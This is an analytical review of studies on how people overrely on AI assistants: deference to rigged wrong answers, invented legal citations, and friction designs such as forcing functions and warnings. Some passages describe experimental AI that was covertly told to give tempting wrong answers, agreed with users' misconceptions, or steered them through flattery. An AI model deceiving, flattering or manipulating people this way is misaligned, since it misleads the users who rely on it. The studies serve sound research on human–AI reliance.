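In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three such experiments with 1,372 people. They found what they call "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the ball's price. The correct answer is 5 cents, but many people think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

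In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation. The researchers randomised which answer it gave for each question, so about half were wrong. Participants could ask the assistant whatever they liked or ignore it.

People with the assistant consulted it on just over half the questions. They followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right where it gave correct answers and 31.5% where it gave faulty ones.

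The 79.8% figure probably overstates how far people deferred. Over half the answers from people working alone were wrong, and many were presumably the same tempting answer, so some participants would have given it anyway. Others may have checked the assistant's explanation and found it convincing, but the researchers couldn't see how carefully people had thought. The drop of about 14 points in accuracy is better evidence of harm, and it is worrying because anyone can check the price of the ball with a little arithmetic, without a second source.

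People with the assistant were also more confident (77.0% on average, against 65.3% for those working alone), and their confidence was not significantly lower if they had received more faulty answers. This is close to a direct test of epistemic integration. The assistant was right only about half the time, and most people kept relying on it. But Naeem and Hauser expect sensitivity to errors to develop over long use, and these people had only seven questions and never found out which answers were wrong. They did show some sensitivity, rejecting 20.2% of faulty answers and 7.3% of correct ones.

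The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether money and feedback would help. One group earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling correct advice from faulty advice, not just more suspicious. But they followed more than half of the faulty answers they asked for. On questions where the assistant was faulty, they got 45.5% right, well below the 64.2% that people with the same incentives got on a question without the assistant.

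Shaw and Nave always gave the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell from this experiment which one helped. The difference matters for the man asking about verapamil and Paxlovid, because he has plenty of motivation to get the answer right, but nobody will tell him right away if it is wrong.

### Losing the option of not knowing

His situation is closer to being asked a question that people can't work out for themselves. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately used a model that got these questions wrong almost every time, although newer models often got most of them right.

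In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When the AI's advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, the share of declined questions fell from 35% to 1%.

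Paying people $0.10 for each right answer and charging them $0.10 for each wrong one made them ask the AI for advice less often and answer somewhat more accurately. But even when reminded of the stakes before every question, people who could consult the AI declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those who couldn't.

These people had no reason to think they knew the answers, and without the AI many of them recognised this. The man with two prescriptions also starts out not knowing, which is useful because it leads people to ask a pharmacist. A false answer of "no interaction" gives him a wrong belief and removes his reason to ask anyone else.

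### Experts catch more errors, but not most of them

Experts should notice more errors, because they know more that could contradict a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the clearest comparison, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

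| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to answer correctly despite a wrong suggestion, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Expertise also helped in the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 among students.

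*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The course evidently didn't make the physicians immune to AI errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group for comparison.

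Experts can also check and still be misled. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians use an AI system and studied the mistakes it made on its own, rather than planting errors. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

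The numbers are small, and the physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which most users of assistants never do. Still, the result complicates the case for showing the relevant passage of the prescribing information beside the answer about verapamil. A careful reader will probably catch an error that the passage plainly contradicts, but a passage that seems to support a wrong answer may make him more certain of it.

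Even people whose task is to look for errors miss many of them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They also rarely changed their own ratings, so noticing a problem often made no difference to their final assessment.

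### Invented citations in court

Outside the laboratory, AI errors have reached court filings. A lawyer's 2023 brief in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* contained ten court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of legal decisions about material invented by AI. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

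Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the filings involve people representing themselves, but many involve lawyers, some of whom used specialist legal software. An invented case is among the easiest AI errors to catch, because anyone with access to court records can find out with a short search that it doesn't exist, yet someone missed this error in each of these filings.

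The database can't show how often this happens. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so he can't count errors that people corrected before filing or never found. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of filings prepared with AI, which nobody knows. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Opponents in a lawsuit also have an unusually strong reason to look for each other's mistakes, so courts probably catch errors that would survive in an office report.

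Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Lee (2026) lists 100 British entries, some of them only suspected cases, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. He provisionally classifies 64% as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers, but warns that these figures don't establish which group makes more errors.

The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 cases to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin attributes mostly to better models and tools. If he is right, the decline doesn't show whether people have become more watchful. The decline may also be smaller than it appears. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that the database held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. Robert lists 1,390 of the 2,334 total cases under 2026, which leaves 944 earlier ones, so Charlotin probably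 found more than 200 of those later. The counts for recent quarters may rise in the same way. Hicks also points out that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that subtly hurt the client, which can't be found by looking up a citation.

Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". That is reasonable for invented citations, given how many people now use AI for legal work, but we can't infer from it how common less noticeable errors are.

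### How an accepted error spreads

A wrong answer that a user accepts can affect later answers in the same conversation, because the model normally reads the earlier messages before it replies. Suppose the man writes, "Good, so I can take both. What time of day is best?" His message treats the error as fact, and a model inclined to agree with him may plan his doses around it. He could then mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and Kazemitabaar (2025) gave novices two chatbots to help with a problem-solving task. One tended to confirm their misconceptions and the other corrected them. They classed 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot as unhelpful overreliance, against 3% with the other, and 71% of participants did not notice the difference between the chatbots.

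People seldom notice manipulation during a conversation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) gave 150 people two conversations containing scripted manipulation, such as flattery or a push towards a particular brand, and let them flag anything manipulative. Eighty percent flagged none of it. Participants who received no warnings followed 71.7% of the recommendations the AI steered them towards. Flattery and excessive agreement worked best. People followed 77.0% of the associated recommendations and flagged only 4.0% of the instances.

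An error can also outlast the conversation. If the assistant's software keeps notes, it might record that the man takes Paxlovid with verapamil and that the combination is safe. Months later, the model would receive that note as background about him, without the exchange that produced it, and he would have little reason to check it. This risk follows from how such software works, but experiments have not yet shown how common it is. The man may also remember the error and repeat it to a relative who never used the assistant.

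Errors in documents reach people who never chose to trust an AI. Charlotin lists a Georgia murder case, *Payne v. State*, in which both a prosecutor and a judge relied on invented or misrepresented decisions, and the state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. In both cases the error had entered a ruling, which people ordinarily have good reason to believe. Legal research databases have had to decide how to represent invented authorities, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes. An assistant that searches the web might find a document containing such an error and cite it as a source.

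Errors also spread when many people ask the same model. Suppose each pharmacist has a 5% chance of being wrong about a certain pair of drugs, independently of the others. A patient who asks two pharmacists has a 1 in 400 chance of getting two wrong answers (0.05 × 0.05). But if an assistant has learned something false about those drugs and repeats it consistently, asking it twice doesn't help, and neither does checking with a friend who uses the same assistant.

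The same thing happens with numerical estimates. If n people estimate a quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 people's errors are uncorrelated, the typical error of their average is a tenth of one person's. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 71% of one person's, and adding thousands more people would hardly reduce it. Human errors are correlated too, such as among doctors who learned from the same outdated textbook, so they only partly cancel. Models' errors are not perfectly correlated either, as shown by the three different birthdays DeepSeek gave.

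Switching to another company's assistant may help less than people expect. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared the limitations that experts and several OpenAI and Google models identified in published papers. The models tended to pick the same limitations as one another, while the experts generally picked different ones that complemented each other. Models that pick the same limitations don't necessarily make the same mistakes, but they will also tend to miss the same limitations.

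A developer who finds a shared error can correct it for every user at once, whereas nobody can retrain every pharmacist overnight. But users who all get the same wrong answer can't discover the error by comparing answers, so someone has to find it another way.

### Whether it is reasonable not to look

Defenders of smooth use can object that these experiments contain far more errors than people normally meet. Shaw and Nave made half of the assistant's answers wrong, Dratsch and colleagues made three in ten of the later suggestions wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose a model that almost always failed. OpenAI reports major errors in about 6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses to ordinary prompts. Participants could not have known that the researchers had rigged the assistant, and they may have trusted it about as much as such assistants usually deserve. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive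 surrender "is not inherently irrational".

Their own numbers support this. If people behaved the same way whatever the assistant's error rate, those with access to it would do better than people working alone as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would get about 69% of the questions right, compared with 46% for people working alone.

Studies of AI systems with their natural error rates also show more benefit than harm. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's answer. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists' accuracy fell in only 0.6% of observations after they saw the AI's output. In a third of those cases, they had adopted a wrong AI answer.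 In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who initially disagreed with an image-reading system were right 95.9% of the time when they then accepted its diagnosis, but only 31.7% of the time when they rejected it.

Expertise can be a disadvantage when the AI is accurate enough. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices when both had help from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. The novices accepted more of its wrong suggestions but scored higher overall, because the tutors sometimes rejected correct ones.

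So the objection successfully defends people who accept most answers unchecked, but it gives much less support to Naeem and Hauser, whose argument depends on users noticing when a tool fails. If accepting answers is reasonable because errors are rare, then the assistant's accuracy justifies it rather than the user's alertness, which is the argument for seamless trust.

People also don't seem to adjust their trust enough when circumstances change. Shaw and Nave's participants who received feedback could see that they were getting answers wrong, but they still followed most of the faulty advice. Seven questions gave them little time to unlearn habits from months of ordinary use, but Marcoccia and colleagues also found that people responded only modestly to money. A good average does little to help someone who gets a wrong answer about his blood pressure.

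A lower error rate could also make people worse at noticing each error, just as Clark's airport scanner operators get bored when suspicious objects are rare. If so, these experiments overestimate how many errors people accept in a week but may underestimate the share they miss.

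## Whether built-in friction improves judgement enough to be worth its cost

If people seldom notice an assistant's errors unprompted, developers can build in something that prompts them. This takes up users' time even when the answer is right, and it may lead them to reject answers they should have accepted. Experimenters have tested five main kinds of friction. For the man asking about verapamil and Paxlovid, they would work like this:

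- Answering first: he has to say whether he thinks the drugs interact before he sees the assistant's answer.
- Delayed display: the assistant holds its answer back for a while, or until he asks for it, so that he has time to form a view.
- Questions: the assistant asks him why its answer might be wrong, or what it has taken for granted.
- Partial answers: the assistant gives him part of the solution and leaves him to work out the rest.
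- Warnings: the assistant, or a separate program that monitors it, marks the passages most likely to be wrong.

All of these except warnings are meant to work as cognitive forcing functions, which make the user think before he can go on. A warning doesn't, because he can read past it without doing anything. Doctors had cognitive forcing functions long before AI assistants existed, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

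### Making people think before they see the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing functions on a task in which participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient 75% of the time.

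The researchers analysed results from 199 people, each of whom tried two designs. Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a statement of the AI's confidence. Three others, called forcing functions, required people to choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Another version had no AI. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

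| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions clearly reduced overreliance on this part of the task, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. On the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

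The forcing functions also barely improved accuracy across all the questions, and the averages in the table suggest why. They imply that when the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time, and people with a forcing function about 67%. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so losing 5 points on its right answers cancelled most of the 19-point gain on its wrong ones.

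People rated the forcing functions as more complex than the immediate suggestions (2.95 vs. 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the forcing functions slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. The correlation between people's ratings and their performance is stronger evidence of a trade-off. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

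A difference of a third of a point on a questionnaire may understate how much friction puts users off, because participants in a paid experiment can't switch to a competitor. Riva, a researcher quoted in the Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate friction better than consumers do. He says users of consumer products "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands".

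### Making the check easier

Explanations did little to protect people in the meal experiment. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is because checking an explanation often takes as much work as doing the task. If an AI estimates the calories in a meal and lists its estimate for each ingredient, anyone checking the total has to estimate every ingredient too. People weigh that effort against the likely benefit, and many decide not to check. If so, an explanation should help when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

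Five studies with 731 people tested this, using mazes with four possible exits. In the first study, a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Half the participants saw only the suggestion, while the other half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

Highlighting the route made no difference to overreliance on small and medium-sized mazes. On the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, and people also seemed to choose the right exit more often. Following a coloured line to check for walls is much easier than solving a maze of that size. In the later studies, people overrelied less when the explanation was easier to follow and when right answers earned more money.

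These results suggest that overreliance depends partly on how much effort people choose to spend, and that a developer may not have to force anyone to think. A link from the assistant's answer to the exact sentence in the prescribing information resembles the highlighted route. Several paragraphs of pharmacology are more like the written directions ("left, up, right") that other participants had to match to the maze step by step.

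The maze tasks, however, make explanations look more useful than they may be elsewhere, because the wrong explanations always contained a visible mistake. An assistant's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no such mistake, or the user may not know enough to see it. Sources may also seem to support a wrong answer, which led physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study to abandon many of their correct answers.

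Partial explanations are meant to help people while leaving them some of the reasoning to do. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. In both, participants got a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers with partial explanations than with none, and fewer still with full ones. So leaving people some of the reasoning did not help them catch more errors than explaining all of it. It is also hard to see how half of the answer about verapamil could be useful.

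### Questions about an AI's plan

Many assistants now write a plan before they start a long task, which gives users a chance to catch mistakes early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help users catch those mistakes. Sarkar is the same researcher who wants AI to act as a provocateur.

In their experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that an AI had written for five writing tasks. The researchers had planted errors in three of the plans. One, for tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting, left out an essential step. One group of participants had to say what the AI had assumed in choosing a particular step. A second had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

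Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions worked best, because the people who were asked it accepted the fewest faulty drafts. But they did significantly better only when compared with the what-if group, which accepted the most. No group did significantly better than the people who just clicked "Proceed".

A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, reverses the order of all four groups in the raw results. The assumptions group comes last for accuracy, at 33%, compared with 52% for people who answered no questions and 58% for the what-if group. The tasks with planted errors also appear easier than the others, although they were harder in the raw results. Both reversals would occur if the analysis had accidentally counted wrong judgements as right ones, but the paper doesn't explain them. Until someone explains them,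 the experiment is a poor basis for choosing either question.

Users' opinions were not a reliable guide to the questions' effectiveness either. They rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, although answering both did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, one said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process", and another said the assumptions question was "more annoying than helpful".

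### Friction in every chatbot reply

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tried six designs that were more drastic. One chatbot required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many words as the user had written. Another made users draft their own response before it replied. A third blurred its reply unless users held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys, which takes both hands and makes copying the text almost impossible. Of the other three, one showed its reply for only 15 seconds, one replied with a single sentence, and one replied only with questions.

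Twenty-four people wrote short paragraphs with each of these six designs, with an ordinary chatbot, and without AI. All six designs increased their workload and made them feel more strongly that the writing was their own. They averaged 3.15 minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice that with the design that required long prompts. All six designs took longer on average than writing without AI.

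Some participants put that extra effort into their writing. One said the chatbot that asked questions gave "directions on what you can think about". Others used it to get round the design. To meet the 20-word minimum, one person padded his prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had written earlier. They found these tricks within an hour, which suggests regular users would soon find more.

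The experiment measured ownership, workload and memory, so it can't show whether people caught more of the chatbot's errors. Its memory results are more relevant to learning. A feeling of ownership doesn't help someone who wants a correct answer about two drugs, and could even make him more attached to a wrong answer.

Asking users to answer first may also work only if they aren't rushed. Chen and Gero cite a study by Zhi and colleagues in which people who started a task on their own before using a language model could think more critically about the task, provided they had enough time. A user in a hurry may type anything to get past the request.

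### People who enjoy thinking, and people who don't

Friction may help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants into two halves by their scores on "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

When the AI was wrong on the complete meal task, forcing functions raised the success rate from 2% to 11% among the half of participants with a higher need for cognition. Among the other half, the rise from 3% to about 6% was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could therefore widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't.

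That warning depends heavily on which part of the task one looks at. When people only had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, the success rate rose almost equally in both groups, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The high group trusted and liked the forcing functions less than immediate suggestions, perhaps because people who already enjoy thinking resent being made to do it, while the low group's ratings hardly changed.

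*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats need for cognition as a reason to adapt an AI's support to each person. But a developer would have to find out who needs more friction, and the people friction would help may be the ones who switch it off if they can.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with the help of biased AI recommendations. None of the three forcing functions tested reduced the influence of the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

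This may be because people who stop to think need something to compare the AI's answer with. In the meal photographs, they could look for the rice. It is much harder to judge from a description whether a stranger in crisis will become violent, and people who think about it for longer may fall back on the same stereotypes that distorted the AI's recommendation. One null result doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it shows that the results of the meal experiment may not carry over to other decisions.

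An earlier experiment suggests a different remedy for biased advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. When a biased AI described the risk without recommending what to do, people's decisions stayed unbiased. This required changing only the kind of advice the AI gave, without making anyone wait or answer extra questions.

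### Warnings, and what happens when people get used to them

A warning takes less of a user's time than a forcing function, and it may work at least as well. In their manipulation experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave four of the five groups a separate program that monitored the conversation and warned them through a cartoon dog. The fifth group had no protection.

People who got a warning at the moment the AI tried to steer them followed 53.7% of its manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% for people without warnings. Another group, who had to type a response to each warning, followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that typing a response made the warnings less effective, but it gives no reason to require one. Warning people about manipulation before the conversation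 did not significantly reduce how often they followed the AI.

The warnings changed what people chose without making them any more likely to report manipulation when they saw it. This fits Clark's hope that a signal can influence people without their fully noticing it. It is less encouraging for Naeem and Hauser, who want people to become aware that a tool is failing.

How a developer presents the warning matters too. The red shading that Villavicencio and colleagues tested backfired, and a plain sentence about what may be wrong is harder to misread than a colour.

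All these experiments were short. The meal task took about 15 minutes, and the sessions with AI plans and chatbots lasted about an hour. An assistant's users might see the same warning several times a day for years, and research on computer security suggests that they would pay less attention to it over time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-scan, eye-tracking and field experiments in which people responded less to security warnings as the warnings repeated, although changing a warning's appearance slowed this decline. They also cite evidence that people are more likely to disregard a warning in the middle of a task than at a quieter moment.

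*Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians and says some studies have found that forcing functions worsen automation bias. A doctor who dismisses 30 unnecessary alerts in a morning may then dismiss an important one without reading it. Developers therefore have a good reason to show few warnings, even if each takes only a second to read.

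### When a check pays

A check takes time and can do harm as well as good. To decide whether it is worthwhile, let p be the chance that the assistant's answer is right, d the chance that a check corrects a wrong answer, and f the chance that it makes a right one wrong. Let L be the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of the check, in the same units as L.

A wrong answer comes up with probability 1 − p, and the check then saves L with probability d. A right answer comes up with probability p, and the check then causes a loss of L with probability f. So a check pays when

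(1 − p)dL − pfL > c

Even if checking takes no time or effort, it improves accuracy only when it corrects more answers than it spoils. If the assistant is right with probability p, and a check corrects a fraction d of wrong answers and spoils a fraction f of right ones, this requires (1 − p)d > pf, or p < d/(d + f). Suppose a check corrects half of all wrong answers and spoils one right answer in 20. The break-even point is then 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. If the assistant is right more than 91% of the time, someone who checks every answer this way will end up with more errors than someone who accepts them all.

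The formula helps explain the meal experiment. Compared with immediate suggestions, the forcing functions raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. With d = 0.19 and f = 0.05, the break-even point is about 79%. The AI was right 75% of the time, just below that point, so we would expect forcing functions to help only slightly. If they had the same effects with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, and people might respond differently to a more accurate AI.

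Experts don't necessarily do better. If every objection by the experts in *EduPanel* had changed a wrong assessment to a right one or a right one to a wrong one, d would have been 0.44, f 0.10, and the break-even point about 0.81.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is often unrealistic. If the assistant wrongly tells the man that his drugs don't interact, his blood pressure could fall dangerously low. If a check leads him to believe wrongly that two harmless drugs interact, he might only waste an afternoon and start his treatment late. Suppose the first kind of error is ten times as harmful as the second. If d is still 0.5 and f is still 0.05, and we ignore the time and effort of checking, the break-even point rises from 0.91 to 0.99. Checking can therefore make sense for drug questions even when the assistant is usually right, although it may slightly increase the total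 number of errors.

The man can also choose a better check. If a ten-second pause makes him reject some answers at random, whether right or wrong, then d is at best equal to f, and the pause lowers his accuracy whenever the assistant is right more than half the time.

A pharmacist might correct 90% of the assistant's wrong answers and spoil 1% of its right ones. If the assistant is right 93% of the time and a wrong answer causes harm L, calling the pharmacist reduces the expected harm by 0.07 × 0.9 × L − 0.93 × 0.01 × L, or about 0.054L. A ten-minute call is then worthwhile if a wrong answer would cause the user more than about three hours of trouble, and a dangerous fall in blood pressure would cause far more.

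### Checking only the doubtful answers

An assistant's accuracy varies from question to question, so checking every answer and checking none are both wasteful. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and is 95% reliable on 800 of them and 60% reliable on the other 200. Suppose also that checking corrects half of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones.

| Answers checked | Number of checks | Errors left |
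|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 104 |
| Only the 200 less reliable ones | 200 | 86 |

Without checks, there are 40 errors among the 800 answers and 80 among the 200. Checking the 200 removes 40 errors and adds 6, which leaves 46. Checking the 800 removes 20 errors but adds 38, because most of those answers are already right and the user changes some of them to wrong ones. That raises the errors among the 800 from 40 to 58, so the user does best to check only the 200.

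The difference in effort is even larger. If each check takes two minutes, checking everything takes more than 33 hours and prevents 16 errors, or about one every two hours. Checking only the 200 takes less than seven hours and prevents 34, or one every 12 minutes.

Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using the most effective forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where they would substantially improve the final decision, and choosing those cases partly by how uncertain the AI is. This would also make the friction less annoying.

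But the policy requires calibration, and in particular an assistant that is less confident about the answers it is more likely to get wrong. If it picked 200 answers at random, checking them would prevent only about three errors. Even a mediocre signal can save people a great deal of time, though. If the assistant is half right about which answers are doubtful, and so marks 100 of the less reliable answers and 100 of the more reliable ones, checking those 200 would leave about 105 errors. That is almost the same number as checking all 1,000 would leave, for a fifth of the work.

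The benefit would shrink if users grew used to the warnings. If they corrected only 20% of the wrong answers among the 200 and still changed 5% of the right ones to wrong ones, 110 errors would remain.

The policy also cannot catch errors that the assistant makes confidently. Of the 86 errors left in the example, 40 are among the answers that nobody checks. If the false "no interaction" is one of those 40, the man gets no warning. A developer might therefore also require a check on every answer about drug interactions, however confident the assistant is. The extra checks would take time, but they would not depend on the assistant detecting its own errors.

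### When the AI is better than the person checking it

Friction makes more sense when the person has something to add, and on some tasks AI now does far better than people. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians, who worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

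Suppose a physician reviews the system's diagnoses on the very hard cases. She improves on it only if (1 − p)d is greater than pf. At the system's accuracy of 83%, this means she has to correct its wrong diagnoses at nearly five times the rate at which she changes right ones to wrong ones. If she corrects a third of its errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, together they will be right about 84.5% of the time, a gain of 1.5 points for reviewing every case. If she changes 10%, they will be right only about 80% of the time, which is worse for patients than using the system alone.

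According to Buçinca and colleagues, studies of tasks such as choosing medical treatments, spotting fake reviews and predicting loan defaults usually found that people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In their own experiment, participants with a forcing function chose the right ingredient 57% of the time, although they could have scored 75% by copying the AI.

A design can also look good in an experiment simply because it gets people to defer to an AI that is much more accurate than they are. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that explanations may improve results only by persuading people to trust the more accurate AI. To avoid this problem, some researchers chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. On those tasks, adding explanations to the AI's suggestions did not improve results, because people followed both right and wrong suggestions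 more often.

Collaboration between a person and an AI system should help most when they make different mistakes and the person can tell whose answer to prefer. A physician may have noticed something about a patient that nobody typed into the system. The simulated cases could not test that, so she may add more on a ward than the gap in scores suggests. Someone also has to deal with the 17% of very hard cases that the system gets wrong.

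Even a physician who is usually wrong on such cases could help to sort them by writing down her own diagnosis first, provided she doesn't insist on it. If her errors were unrelated to the system's and the two hardly ever made the same mistake, they would agree on about 30% of the cases and would almost always be right about those. On the other 70%, the system would be right only about 76% of the time, so those are the cases on which to order another test or consult a specialist. In practice their errors would probably be related, since some cases are hard for everyone, and agreement would then be less reassuring.

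## Whether easy reliance erodes skill

Writing down a diagnosis before seeing an AI system's can help a physician tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, but only if she can still diagnose patients herself. The experiments on forcing functions mostly measured how accurate people were at the time, so they can't show whether people who use an assistant every day keep the abilities it replaces.

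Using an assistant could do three kinds of damage. A person can lose a skill she had, as an experienced surgeon might. She can fail to acquire it, as a trainee who has never operated without AI might. Or she can give up sooner when the assistant is gone, even on work she can do. A lost skill may come back with practice, but someone who never learned it has nothing to recover, and someone who gives up early may need only a reason to keep going.

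The best evidence comes from trials in which researchers randomly choose who gets an assistant. Without random assignment, heavy AI users may have differed from everyone else to begin with.

### Fractions without the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people received 15 fraction problems. About half had an assistant, GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each solution, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". Everyone did the last three problems without an assistant. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

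People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped nearly twice as many.

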